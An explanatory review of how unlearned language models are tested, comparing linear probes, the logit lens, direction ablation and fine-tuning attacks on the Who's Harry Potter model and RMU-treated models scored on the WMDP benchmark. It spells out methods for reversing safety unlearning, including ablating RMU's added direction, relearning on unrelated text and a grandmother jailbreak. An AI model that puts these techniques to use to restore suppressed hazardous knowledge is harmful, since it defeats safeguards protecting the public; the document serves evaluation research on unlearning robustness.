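# Probing and fine-tuning attacks compared on unlearned language models

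## What unlearning is and how unlearned models are tested

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It started as a way to protect privacy. European law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and a company that trained a model on that data may then have to undo its effect on the model. For language models, people now also want to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. An *unlearned model* is a language model that someone has trained further or edited so that it no longer shows such knowledge.

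A model that no longer shows knowledge may still have it. It may stop answering questions about a virus because the facts have gone from its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), or because something now keeps the facts from reaching the output. The two cases look alike from outside, so researchers have turned to tests that go inside the model. Some tests read its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Others change the model a little and then ask it the questions again. It matters which kind is better at finding leftover knowledge, particularly to a developer who plans to publish a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can read the model's activations or change it in the same ways.

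### What counts as success

Unlearning starts from two collections of text or questions, a *forget set* of what the model should lose and a *retain set* of what it should keep. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out and defends the classical definition, in which the forget set F is an exact subset of the training data D and the ideal is the model that training on D without F would have produced. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this ideal the *retain model*. Because training involves chance, the classical definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained without F, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ.

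Almost nobody can afford to retrain a real language model from scratch without the data it is meant to forget. There are two partial workarounds. One is to use invented facts, as the TOFU benchmark does with its questions about fictitious authors. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes a retrained model available for comparison. The other is to filter the data before training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers pretrained language models on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, alongside an unfiltered counterpart. Filtering misses some hazardous text and removes some harmless text, so it only approximates retraining without the data, but it produces a large model trained on little of the hazardous material.

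Hazardous knowledge doesn't fit the classical definition well, because nobody can list every training document that contributed to what a model knows about a subject like virology. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve "unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset and describe the work on hazardous knowledge as suppressing a capability. Other researchers generally still use "unlearning" for both.

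Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define unlearning without a retain model. Suppose a model has learned a fact that nobody could guess, such as that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If unlearning removed the fact, the resulting weights would not differ in any predictable way from the weights we would get if the answer had been 1949 and the training data had said so. This means the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer would be zero. If it is above zero, the weights still contain some of the knowledge, even if it is well hidden.

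This standard is clear, but checking it directly would take a great many training runs in both worlds. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a more practical standard, under which unlearning for safety has failed if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them with data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

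### The questions

Accuracy here mostly means accuracy on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned academics and technical consultants to write four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would be dangerous, so the questions instead cover precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. The first release had 4,157 questions; the conference version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They are more cautious about interpreting a high score, because a model that knows the components may still be unable to combine them.

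The questions are only for testing. To unlearn biology, the same researchers assembled a forget set of relevant papers from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, they used passages from GitHub. They also gathered retain sets close to each subject, but used general Wikipedia text as the retain set in their own training. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

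A model can fall to 25% on WMDP, the score expected from random guessing, because it has forgotten biology or because it has lost its general abilities. Researchers usually check for general loss with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects and, according to *ICCU* (2026), roughly 14,000 test questions. If the MMLU score drops along with the WMDP score, the unlearning method has damaged abilities it was not meant to remove.

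Most of the studies score both benchmarks by *forced-choice accuracy*. The prompt contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The scorer compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Forced-choice accuracy is the share of questions for which that letter is correct.

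A model that would otherwise have written an apology or gibberish still gets a score this way, because the four answer letters can always be ranked. Łucki and colleagues therefore use the method to detect knowledge that is present even when the model refuses to answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that multiple-choice scores for ordinary chat models mainly measure knowledge and do not assess the mechanisms that make a model refuse.

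A drawback of this method is that picking the right letter is much easier than writing a correct and usable answer. Feng and colleagues describe a second way to score the same question, which leaves the options out of the prompt, computes the average log-probability per token of each option's full text, and selects the option with the highest average. A model could do well when scored on letters and badly when scored on text, so it helps to check which method a study used.

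If a model guesses on all 1,273 questions, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so any score from about 22.6% to 27.4% is consistent with guessing.

### Reading the activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with seven billion weights. At every layer, each token has an activation vector h, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the output layer turns h into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

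A *linear probe* tries to predict the answer from h before the model has finished. Li and colleagues gave the unlearned model the WMDP questions and recorded its activations at each layer. For each layer, they trained a classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The classifier computes Wh + b, where W is a matrix with four rows and b is a list of four numbers, one for each answer letter, and predicts the letter with the highest result. This gives a held-out accuracy for every layer without changing the model.

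The probe has to be tested on the held-out half because it can fit its training half perfectly even if the activations contain no biology. If h has 4,096 entries, W has more than 16,000, while half of the biology set supplies only about 636 training questions. The probe can't learn the facts in the held-out questions, because it isn't trained on them. It can learn how the activations mark the correct option, if they do so in much the same way across questions and a weighted sum can pick out the mark. Otherwise, its accuracy on new questions stays near chance, however much biology the model retains.

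Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, used questions with two options, for which chance is 50%. They trained both supervised probes, which learn from an answer key, and unsupervised probes, which look for a direction that separates contrasting answers without using the key.

The *logit lens* needs no training. It passes the activation at a middle layer straight through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers, and compares the scores for A, B, C and D. Łucki and colleagues did this after every layer and at several points inside each layer. They preceded each question with an instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, to make the four letters more prominent. The result is again one accuracy per layer.

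The logit lens is not fitted to an answer key, so it cannot learn answers from one. Its weakness is that it assumes a middle layer encodes an answer in the format the output layer expects. The tuned lens, a variant that Epifantsev and colleagues use, relaxes this assumption by training a small correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output. Generative probes, which appeared in 2026, go further by training a new output layer to write free text from a middle layer's activations.

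The result of any of these tests depends on how a study reduces the accuracies of 32 layers to one number. Łucki and colleagues report the best layer's accuracy for the logit lens. If the answers from 32 layers were random and independent on 1,273 questions, the best layer would score about 27.5% on average. Real layers are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but a best-layer score of 27% or 28% is not evidence of knowledge.

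### Changing the activations

*Direction ablation*, which some papers call orthogonalization, also requires access to the model's internals, but uses it to change the model's computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to switch off refusals in chat models, and other researchers later applied it to unlearned models.

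Łucki and colleagues first found a direction at each layer. They ran questions about the forget set through both the original and unlearned models and recorded the output of every layer. At each layer, they averaged each model's activations and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting *difference-in-means* vector shows how unlearning changed the activations on average for this kind of text. Dividing it by its length gives a vector r of length one.

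Then the model answers questions while the tester removes r from its activations. At each layer, every activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component from h. For example, in two dimensions, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h·r = 3, so the tester subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) and gets h′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of h′ with r is zero, so h′ has no component along r, while the component at right angles to r is unchanged. Swapping which average was subtracted from which flips the sign of r, but this doesn't change h′ because r appears twice in the formula and the signs cancel.

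For an attacker without the original model, Łucki and colleagues estimate the same direction more roughly by contrasting the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text.

The final step is to ask the WMDP questions as usual and compute forced-choice accuracy. Direction ablation works on the model's internals, as a probe does, but its score comes from the model's own answers, so it can reveal knowledge that a probe misses. Suppose unlearning has taught an early layer to add a large fixed vector whenever the text turns to viruses, which is roughly how RMU, the method introduced with WMDP, works. The later layers then receive unusable input and never retrieve the fact. A probe finds nothing because the fact is absent from the activations, though it may remain intact in the later layers' weights. Removing the vector allows those layers to function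 normally again.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the projection doesn't guarantee a meaningful h′, and that some models produce nonsense after it. A low WMDP score under ablation may therefore mean only that the tester has broken the model, so it is useful to measure MMLU under the same ablation too.

### Changing the weights

In a *fine-tuning attack*, also called relearning, the tester trains the unlearned model further on a small amount of text, asks the WMDP questions again, and compares its accuracy before and after. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two ways to do the training. One updates all the weights. The other, LoRA, freezes the weights and trains small additional matrices that add a correction to them. Łucki and colleagues use LoRA, with between 5 and 1,000 examples and three passes over the data, and plot accuracy against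 the number of examples.

How to read the curve depends almost entirely on the training data, and they compare three kinds.

- *The forget set itself.* This is the strongest attack and the hardest to interpret, since the text may contain the answers. A rise in accuracy could be recovery or plain learning.
- *Related but disjoint text*, such as the retain set for biology. It belongs to the same broad field but leaves out the hazardous part.
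- *Unrelated text*, in this case WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with minimal overlap with the hazardous material.

Fine-tuning on data that should not contain the removed knowledge, such as the retain set or WikiText, is called *unrelated fine-tuning*. A few encyclopedia passages about other topics cannot teach a model which protein a particular virus uses. If the model answers such questions correctly afterwards, the facts were still in its weights and the fine-tuning only undid whatever was blocking them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) explicitly requires that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions.

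The condition is hard to meet because disjoint texts can still share information. For example, knowledge of general biology helps answer many questions about pathogens. This is one reason to prefer WikiText as evidence, even if fine-tuning on the retain set restores accuracy faster.

The table orders the four tests by what they act on. The last column groups them differently, with direction ablation in the same group as fine-tuning.

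| Test | What it does to the model | What the tester fits | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reads activations | A small classifier, on questions with known answers | The classifier |
| Logit lens | Reads activations | Nothing | The model's output layer, applied early |
| Direction ablation | Changes activations | An average difference, usually one per layer | The model's own answers |
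| Fine-tuning attack | Changes weights | The weights, on a small amount of text | The model's own answers |

The distinction between changing activations and changing weights is a little artificial. Arditi and colleagues show that replacing each matrix W that writes to the activations with W − rrᵀW builds the projection into the weights permanently, and that the model then behaves just as it does when the projection is applied to its activations. In practice, ablation differs from fine-tuning in that it involves no training on text.

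### Recovered share

An attack that brings a model to 54% is impressive if the original scored 60% and much less so if the original scored 90%. The *recovered share* puts such results on one scale:

recovered share = (accuracy after the attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% before unlearning, 30% after it and 54% after an attack. Unlearning removed 30 points and the attack restored 24, so the recovered share is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. The share is 0% if the attack has no effect and 100% if it restores the original accuracy. It can exceed 100%, for instance when the attack also makes the model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

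The ratio becomes unreliable when unlearning had little to remove. If the original model had scored only 40%, the denominator would be 10 points, and a random change of 2 points in the final accuracy would move the recovered share by 20 percentage points, compared with about 7 in the first example. For a probe, the ceiling should be the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on the original model, rather than the original model's forced-choice accuracy.

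Deeb and Roger report a similar-sounding but different measure, the "Recovery Rate", which divides the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Unlike the recovered share, it does not subtract the unlearned model's accuracy before fine-tuning. In the invented example, if the original model stays at 60% and the unlearned model stays at 30% after fine-tuning, the recovered share is zero but the Recovery Rate is 50%.

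### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Tests can miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger stress that linear probes work on the activations and are not powerful enough to detect information that exists only in the weights. Direction ablation misses knowledge if the obstruction does not lie along the direction the tester removed. Deeb and Roger note that fine-tuning could also fail against a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts would not help uncover the rest. They also say that a failed attack does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone, since the tester may have chosen the wrong learning rate or stopped too soon.

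The opposite error is to report knowledge that the test itself supplied. Fine-tuning on the forget set can clearly cause this error, but Feng and colleagues argue that many other evaluations also put new information into the model while purporting to measure what was already there. Probes can be misleading too. Multiple-choice questions often contain cues unrelated to the subject, such as the correct option being the longest, and a classifier trained on hundreds of answered questions can learn them. A direction averaged over many questions is less likely to supply the answers itself, since it uses the same vector at a given layer for every question and has little room to store a thousand separate answers.

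To avoid this second error, testers can run the same test on a control model that never had the knowledge and see whether its accuracy also rises. Such a model is easy to obtain when the facts are invented, and pretraining on filtered text makes it possible for real hazards. Deeb and Roger point out that a relearning curve has no baseline without such a model. The tester may see accuracy return after a certain number of steps but not know whether a model that had truly lost the facts would have needed more.

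## Early 2024: the Harry Potter model under eight tests

In early 2024, Lynch and colleagues applied both probes and a fine-tuning attack to "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat that two Microsoft researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed, one had tried fine-tuning and two had looked for knowledge inside a model, but none had done both.

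### How the model was made

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted a model that behaves as if its training data had never included the Harry Potter books. The obvious approach, training on the books while penalizing the model for every next word it predicts correctly, didn't work well for them because most of the words in a novel have nothing to do with its story. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Where the text names Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" takes many training steps, and then the model switches to "Hermione".

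"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" trained the model to output a generic prediction for every token in the books, which is an estimate of what a model that had never read them would predict next.

Eldan and Russinovich first used GPT-4 to build a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. It listed expressions peculiar to the books from random passages and suggested ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Tom" for "Ron". They then put the substitutes into the text, ran the original model on the result and recorded its scores for every possible next token, denoted v_translated.

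The dictionary misses some things, so they also trained a copy of the model further on the books. This *reinforced model* brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. If a token scores higher in the reinforced model than in v_translated, it probably belongs to the books, and they lowered its score:

v_generic = v_translated − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_translated)

They set α to 5. As an invented example, suppose "Ron" scores 4 in v_translated and 9 in the reinforced model, while "her" scores 3 in both. "Ron" drops to 4 − 5 × (9 − 4) = −21 and "her" stays at 3, so "her" becomes the target.

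Finally, they trained the original model on the original text with these generic targets. The text still mentions Hermione and wands, but the model learns to continue it as if it were any other story. The text contained 3.1 million tokens, with 2.1 million from the books and the rest from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. About 150 training steps were enough. Scores on seven common benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

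This procedure directly changes what the model writes after a Harry Potter passage, but it may or may not remove the facts. Eldan and Russinovich warned that testing with prompts could miss knowledge that more adversarial methods would find, and they published the model so that others could attack it.

### The Familiarity score

The main measure of forgetting, *Familiarity*, uses 300 prompts that hint at the books and stop mid-sentence. The model continues each one, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3. A 3 means the continuation contains names or details unique to Harry Potter that were not in the prompt. A 2 means it contains typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt did not suggest. A 1 means it may be a lucky guess. The score is the average over all continuations, with each 3 counted as one point, each 2 as 0.2 and everything else as zero. For example, ten continuations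 with three 3s and two 2s would score 3.4 ÷ 10 = 0.34.

Eldan and Russinovich measured a 98% fall, from 0.290 to 0.007. Lynch and colleagues measured a 77% fall, to 0.09, which implies about 0.39 for the original model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) later reported 0.533 for the same original model in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

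Grading errors may explain part of this wide spread for one public model under one scoring rule. Eldan and Russinovich checked their final model's continuations by hand because GPT-4 seemed inaccurate at the task. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, tried the grading prompt with a smaller grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 questions and found a precision of 0.28, so most of the answers the grader flagged did not reveal knowledge of the books. Familiarity is therefore safer for comparing models within a study than across studies.

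### Six tests besides probing and fine-tuning

Lynch and colleagues first translated the Familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. This suggests that the unlearning carries over to other languages, but Llama-2 did too poorly in both languages to support a firm conclusion.

Two jailbreak prompts, one about a grandmother who used to read the books aloud, modestly raised the unlearned model's Familiarity. Putting the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series before the prompt also raised it.

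As a simple baseline, the researchers told the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. Its Familiarity score fell, but less than the unlearned model's. They also checked whether unlearning had damaged related knowledge and found lower Familiarity in four of five subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

The remaining test replaced Familiarity with 1,239 trivia questions that GPT-4 had written. The unlearned model scored much closer to the original than it had on Familiarity when the models chose between two answers. When they wrote short answers for GPT-4 to grade, the unlearned model did better than the original.

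### The probes

The probing test reused the two-option trivia questions, which came in easy and hard versions. Both versions had the same correct answers, but the false answers in the hard version were more plausible and more closely related to Harry Potter.

Lynch and colleagues trained one supervised linear probe per layer on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They also trained unsupervised probes with Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It takes pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as a question followed by one answer and then by the other. The probe gives the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimizes

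(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

A probe that outputs 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1, so training can find a direction that separates true from false without identifying which end means true. Lynch and colleagues used the training labels only to determine that.

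The supervised probes were about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and slightly but noticeably less accurate for hard ones. In every case, the probes were more accurate than the original model was when it answered the questions normally.

On easy questions, the unsupervised probes reached similar accuracies in the two models, again higher than the accuracy of the original model's own answers, but they did much worse in some layers of the unlearned model. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the probes in those layers may have picked up another feature that differs consistently between the two statements. On hard questions, the unsupervised probes barely matched the accuracy of the models' own answers, and their accuracy varied across layers in both models.

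### The fine-tuning attack

For the fine-tuning attack, Lynch and colleagues trained the unlearned model on five-sentence excerpts from the first three books. One run used 800 sentences and the other 8,000, about 1% and 10% of the whole series. They used LoRA, a method available to an attacker with little computing power, and gave the original Llama-2 the same training for comparison. They then used prompts that drew on all seven books to measure Familiarity.

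After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model's Familiarity came close to that of the original model without fine-tuning. It remained below that of the original model given the same fine-tuning.

Measured against the untouched original, the recovered share is close to 100%. The original model given the same training is a fairer reference, because thousands of sentences about Hogwarts could make almost any model write more about Hogwarts. The attack brought back much of the behavior that the unlearning had suppressed, but there was still a gap between the attacked model and the equally trained original.

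### What the tests disagreed about

The unlearned model's answers to ordinary trivia questions already showed the knowledge that the probes found. On the two-option questions, it chose the right letter nearly as often as the original model. The probe results differed greatly from the Familiarity score, but much less from the model's behavior in general.

Lynch and colleagues suggest that Familiarity is low because the unlearning trained the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which the Familiarity score rewards. A two-option question, by contrast, needs only an A or a B. This can't be the whole explanation, since the model also did well on short-answer questions, where it may have to write a name such as "Hedwig".

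The short-answer result may depend on how the questions are asked. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) asked the published model 62 "who" and "what" questions. They sampled 2,000 answers to each at a high temperature, which makes the output more random, and the correct answer appeared much less often than it did with the original model. However, they had chosen questions that the original answers easily, which left more room for a drop. The two-option result is therefore better evidence of near-parity than the short-answer one.

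These experiments also do not show whether probes or fine-tuning are more sensitive to leftover knowledge, because the two methods were tested on different tasks. The probes were used to choose between two trivia answers, while the fine-tuned model was used to continue a story. A linear probe writes no text, so it has no Familiarity score. One could test the fine-tuned model on the trivia questions, but the unlearned and original models already had similar scores on those, so any estimate of the share of that gap recovered by fine-tuning would be unreliable.

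### What a probe could get right without the books

A linear probe that reads the right answer from a model's activations may be relying on very little knowledge of the books. If an easy question asks which sport wizards play on broomsticks, "Quidditch" or "basketball", someone who had never opened the books would pick the strange word. A probe could learn to do the same, and would do it equally well on the original and unlearned models. This would fit the supervised results, in which a gap appeared only when the false answers were more plausible. It would also fit a small loss of real knowledge that the easy questions were too coarse to detect.

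Separating these explanations would require running the same probes on a version of Llama-2 that was never trained on the books, but none exists. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give some idea of what the probes might show. They trained language models with a billion weights on Wikipedia, with and without certain articles, and compared the probability of the right answer to a fill-in question with the average for several plausible wrong ones. For some facts that appeared in only one article, the model trained without that article still favored the right answer, presumably because the fact could be inferred from related articles.

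One model was trained on a general collection of web text plus the seven Harry Potter books, and another on the same collection without the books. The model trained on the books did better on 200 fill-in questions. Such questions can therefore detect knowledge from the books, but only by comparison with a model that wasn't trained on them.

Eldan and Russinovich set out to imitate a model trained on everything except the Harry Potter books. Such a model would still have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, and they describe the loss of that knowledge as an unwanted side effect. They also reported a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and argued that a model could produce all of them without training on the books. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that even a retrained model is an unreliable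 standard, because it can infer or reproduce content that its developers deliberately left out.

By this definition, unlearning can succeed even if the model still answers easy trivia correctly. But such answers contradict the broader claim in the abstract of *Who's Harry Potter?* that the method effectively erases the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content. The unlearned model seems to have kept most of the knowledge that helped the original Llama-2 with the easy questions, whether it came from the books or from Wikipedia.

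The fine-tuning attack lacks the same control. Lynch and colleagues could not compare the unlearned Llama-2 with a version trained without the Harry Potter books, but Ghosal and colleagues made that comparison for their own small models. They used a different unlearning method, negative preference optimization, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget text. They then fine-tuned the models on some passages of Harry Potter and measured how well the models predicted others. Fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 10 steps, whereas the model trained without the books showed no such sudden improvement. That speed is good evidence that the unlearned model still had knowledge of the books.

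### Later tests of the model

Sheshadri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the eight tests, measured Familiarity again under several kinds of prompt. Their unlearned model was probably a copy they had trained themselves with the same method, since its scores differ between their training set-ups. Its Familiarity was 0.044, against 0.533 for the original. When they translated the prompts into Spanish or added a jailbreak, a summary or an excerpt from the first book, the unlearned model scored between 0.037 and 0.071, and the original between 0.463 and 0.705. By this measure, the unlearning held up well against simple prompt changes. They did not run probes or a fine-tuning attack on their Harry Potter models.

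Other prompts do bring out Harry Potter material from models made to unlearn the books. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) found this in an early audit, described in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports the same result for questions in Russian, and To and Le found it with automatically optimized strings of text.

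Seyitoğlu and colleagues recovered more of the unlearned information by changing the model's activations. For each question, they wrote versions with ordinary names in place of the Harry Potter ones and averaged the model's activations on them. They subtracted this average from the activations on the real question, which left a vector for what makes the question about Harry Potter. They doubled it and added it back just before the last layer, only while the model chose the first token of its answer.

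They then scored each sampled answer by how common its most frequent word was among all the samples, and measured how well this score separated correct from incorrect answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model reached 0.98, the unlearned model 0.75, and the unlearned model with the added vector 0.92. The vector comes from the unlearned model's own activations on the question, without training on the answers, so the improvement is hard to explain unless the model still had the knowledge. The same procedure failed on a model that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors.

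*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* pointed out that the first three books directly answer some of Lynch and colleagues' prompts, such as one about Harry's friends, and then returned to fine-tuning. Its researchers trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter text and then unlearned that text with Eldan and Russinovich's method. To attack the unlearned model, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the text and fine-tuned on a sample of the rest. Before the attack, the model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterward, it answered "Hermione Granger", a name that did not appear in the fine-tuning text. The attack recovered the name in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

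## 2024: RMU passes linear probing and is reversed by removing a direction

The probes and the fine-tuning attack on the Harry Potter model measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP questions, made a closer comparison possible. Using linear probes, they found almost no hazardous knowledge in models treated with RMU. A few months later, two other researchers removed a direction for each subject from the activations of one of those models and retested it on the WMDP questions. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost in biology.

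### How RMU works

RMU trains a model on its activations at a single layer, whereas many unlearning methods train it on its output. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference and draws a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed throughout training.

The *forget loss* takes each token t of a hazardous text and measures how far the updated model's activation is from a long vector in the direction of u:

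L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h_updated(t) − c·u‖²

The number c sets the length of the target, which doesn't depend on what the text says. The *retain loss* applies to ordinary text and measures how far the activations have moved from those of the frozen copy:

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_updated(t) − h_frozen(t)‖²

Training minimizes L_forget + α·L_retain. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. As an invented example in two dimensions, let u = (0.6, 0.8), so the target is c·u = (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with the activation (1, 0) then has a forget loss of 2.9² + 5.2², or about 35. If training shifts a harmless token's activation by only 0.1, the retain term grows by 1,200 × 0.01 = 12. Pushing all text toward u would therefore add far more to the retain term than it removed from the forget loss, so a low total loss requires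 a change that affects hazardous topics and hardly anything else.

In Zephyr, the loss applies to the output of layer 7, counting from 0, and training updates only the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7. The MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The other 29 layers keep their original weights.

RMU's random target came out of an experiment. The first version of the method, CUT, pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and random vectors of the same length worked equally well. The researchers suggest that later layers process such long activations poorly.

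When a hazardous topic appears in the prompt, the first five layers therefore run exactly as before. The three edited layers add a large vector to the activations, and the 24 layers after them receive input unlike anything in their training. The model usually writes gibberish. On other topics it behaves almost normally, as the scores before and after RMU show (in percent):

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
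|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The biology scores are close to chance but still higher than guessing would explain. The overall losses on MMLU are small, but Zephyr's score in the neighboring field of virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

### Probes and fine-tuning in the WMDP paper

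Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the unlearned models to check for knowledge that the models' answers might not reveal. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, for both subjects and for models of different sizes. The researchers concluded that RMU does not just mask the information.

They also tried GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a request. On the original Yi-34B it succeeded within 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, though they tried just one prompt per subject.

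Elsewhere, the same paper says more cautiously that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it edits only three layers. The paper therefore includes a fine-tuning attack. This experiment unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, because Zephyr's chat training made it hard to fine-tune on plain text. Training the unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss leveled off restored its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions.

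Together, the two results suggest, but don't quite show, that fine-tuning found what probes missed. The fine-tuning results come from the first release, when the method was still CUT, and from a different model. The GitHub passages in the forget set could also have taught the model some of the answers again.

### Removing the junk

Direction ablation avoids this problem because it involves no training on text. Andy Arditi, who had helped develop the method for refusals, tried it on RMU with Bilal Chughtai in July 2024, using the original Zephyr and its published RMU version. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), they describe their work as an informal exploration of a few days.

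Arditi and Chughtai first ran hazardous prompts through both models and compared the activations at the last token. The activations were nearly identical up to the start of layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7. There they diverged sharply, and the RMU model's activation vectors became much longer. Arditi and Chughtai call the added vector "junk".

They estimated its direction by taking the difference between the two models' mean activations on the hazardous prompts, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They then removed both directions from all of the RMU model's intermediate activations while it answered.

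The model became coherent again, and its activations looked much more like the original model's, but its answers were still sometimes wrong. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines. With the direction removed, the RMU model replied in a normal sentence but incorrectly said that no such mutation was known.

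The WMDP questions gave a better measure of how often the facts came back. Arditi and Chughtai estimated that ablation recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues give the biology result as 54.2% accuracy. They measured 64.4% for the original model and 29.9% for the unlearned one, so ablation recovered 24.3 of the 34.5 points lost, or 70%, which agrees with the estimate. The cybersecurity figure is less certain because RMU had lowered accuracy there by only about 16 points.

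Arditi and Chughtai attributed the rest of the gap to a deeper kind of unlearning. RMU's training changes what the neurons in the edited MLPs write but not what activates them. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that neurons that used to contribute knowledge on hazardous topics now write junk, so removing the junk doesn't restore the knowledge. Their preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

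A simpler possibility is that their ablation was too crude to remove the whole obstruction, because it used one direction per subject throughout the model. When Łucki and colleagues later estimated a separate direction for each layer, biology accuracy returned to its original level, which makes deeper unlearning unlikely in that subject.

### Why the probes found nothing

A linear probe can read an answer only if the model has computed it. In the original Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could first decode correct answers with the logit lens at layer 19. A trained probe might find them somewhat earlier, but probably not in the first five layers, which are the only ones in the RMU model that still process hazardous text normally. Activations in layers 0 to 4 match those of the original model, which hasn't computed the answer by then, and the later layers work from corrupted input. Probing every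 layer therefore doesn't help, because none of them contains the answer.

RMU did not change the weights of the later layers, so whatever they contributed to an answer is still there. Deeb and Roger cite RMU as an example of this limit of probes, which fail on RMU models even though attackers can jailbreak those models.

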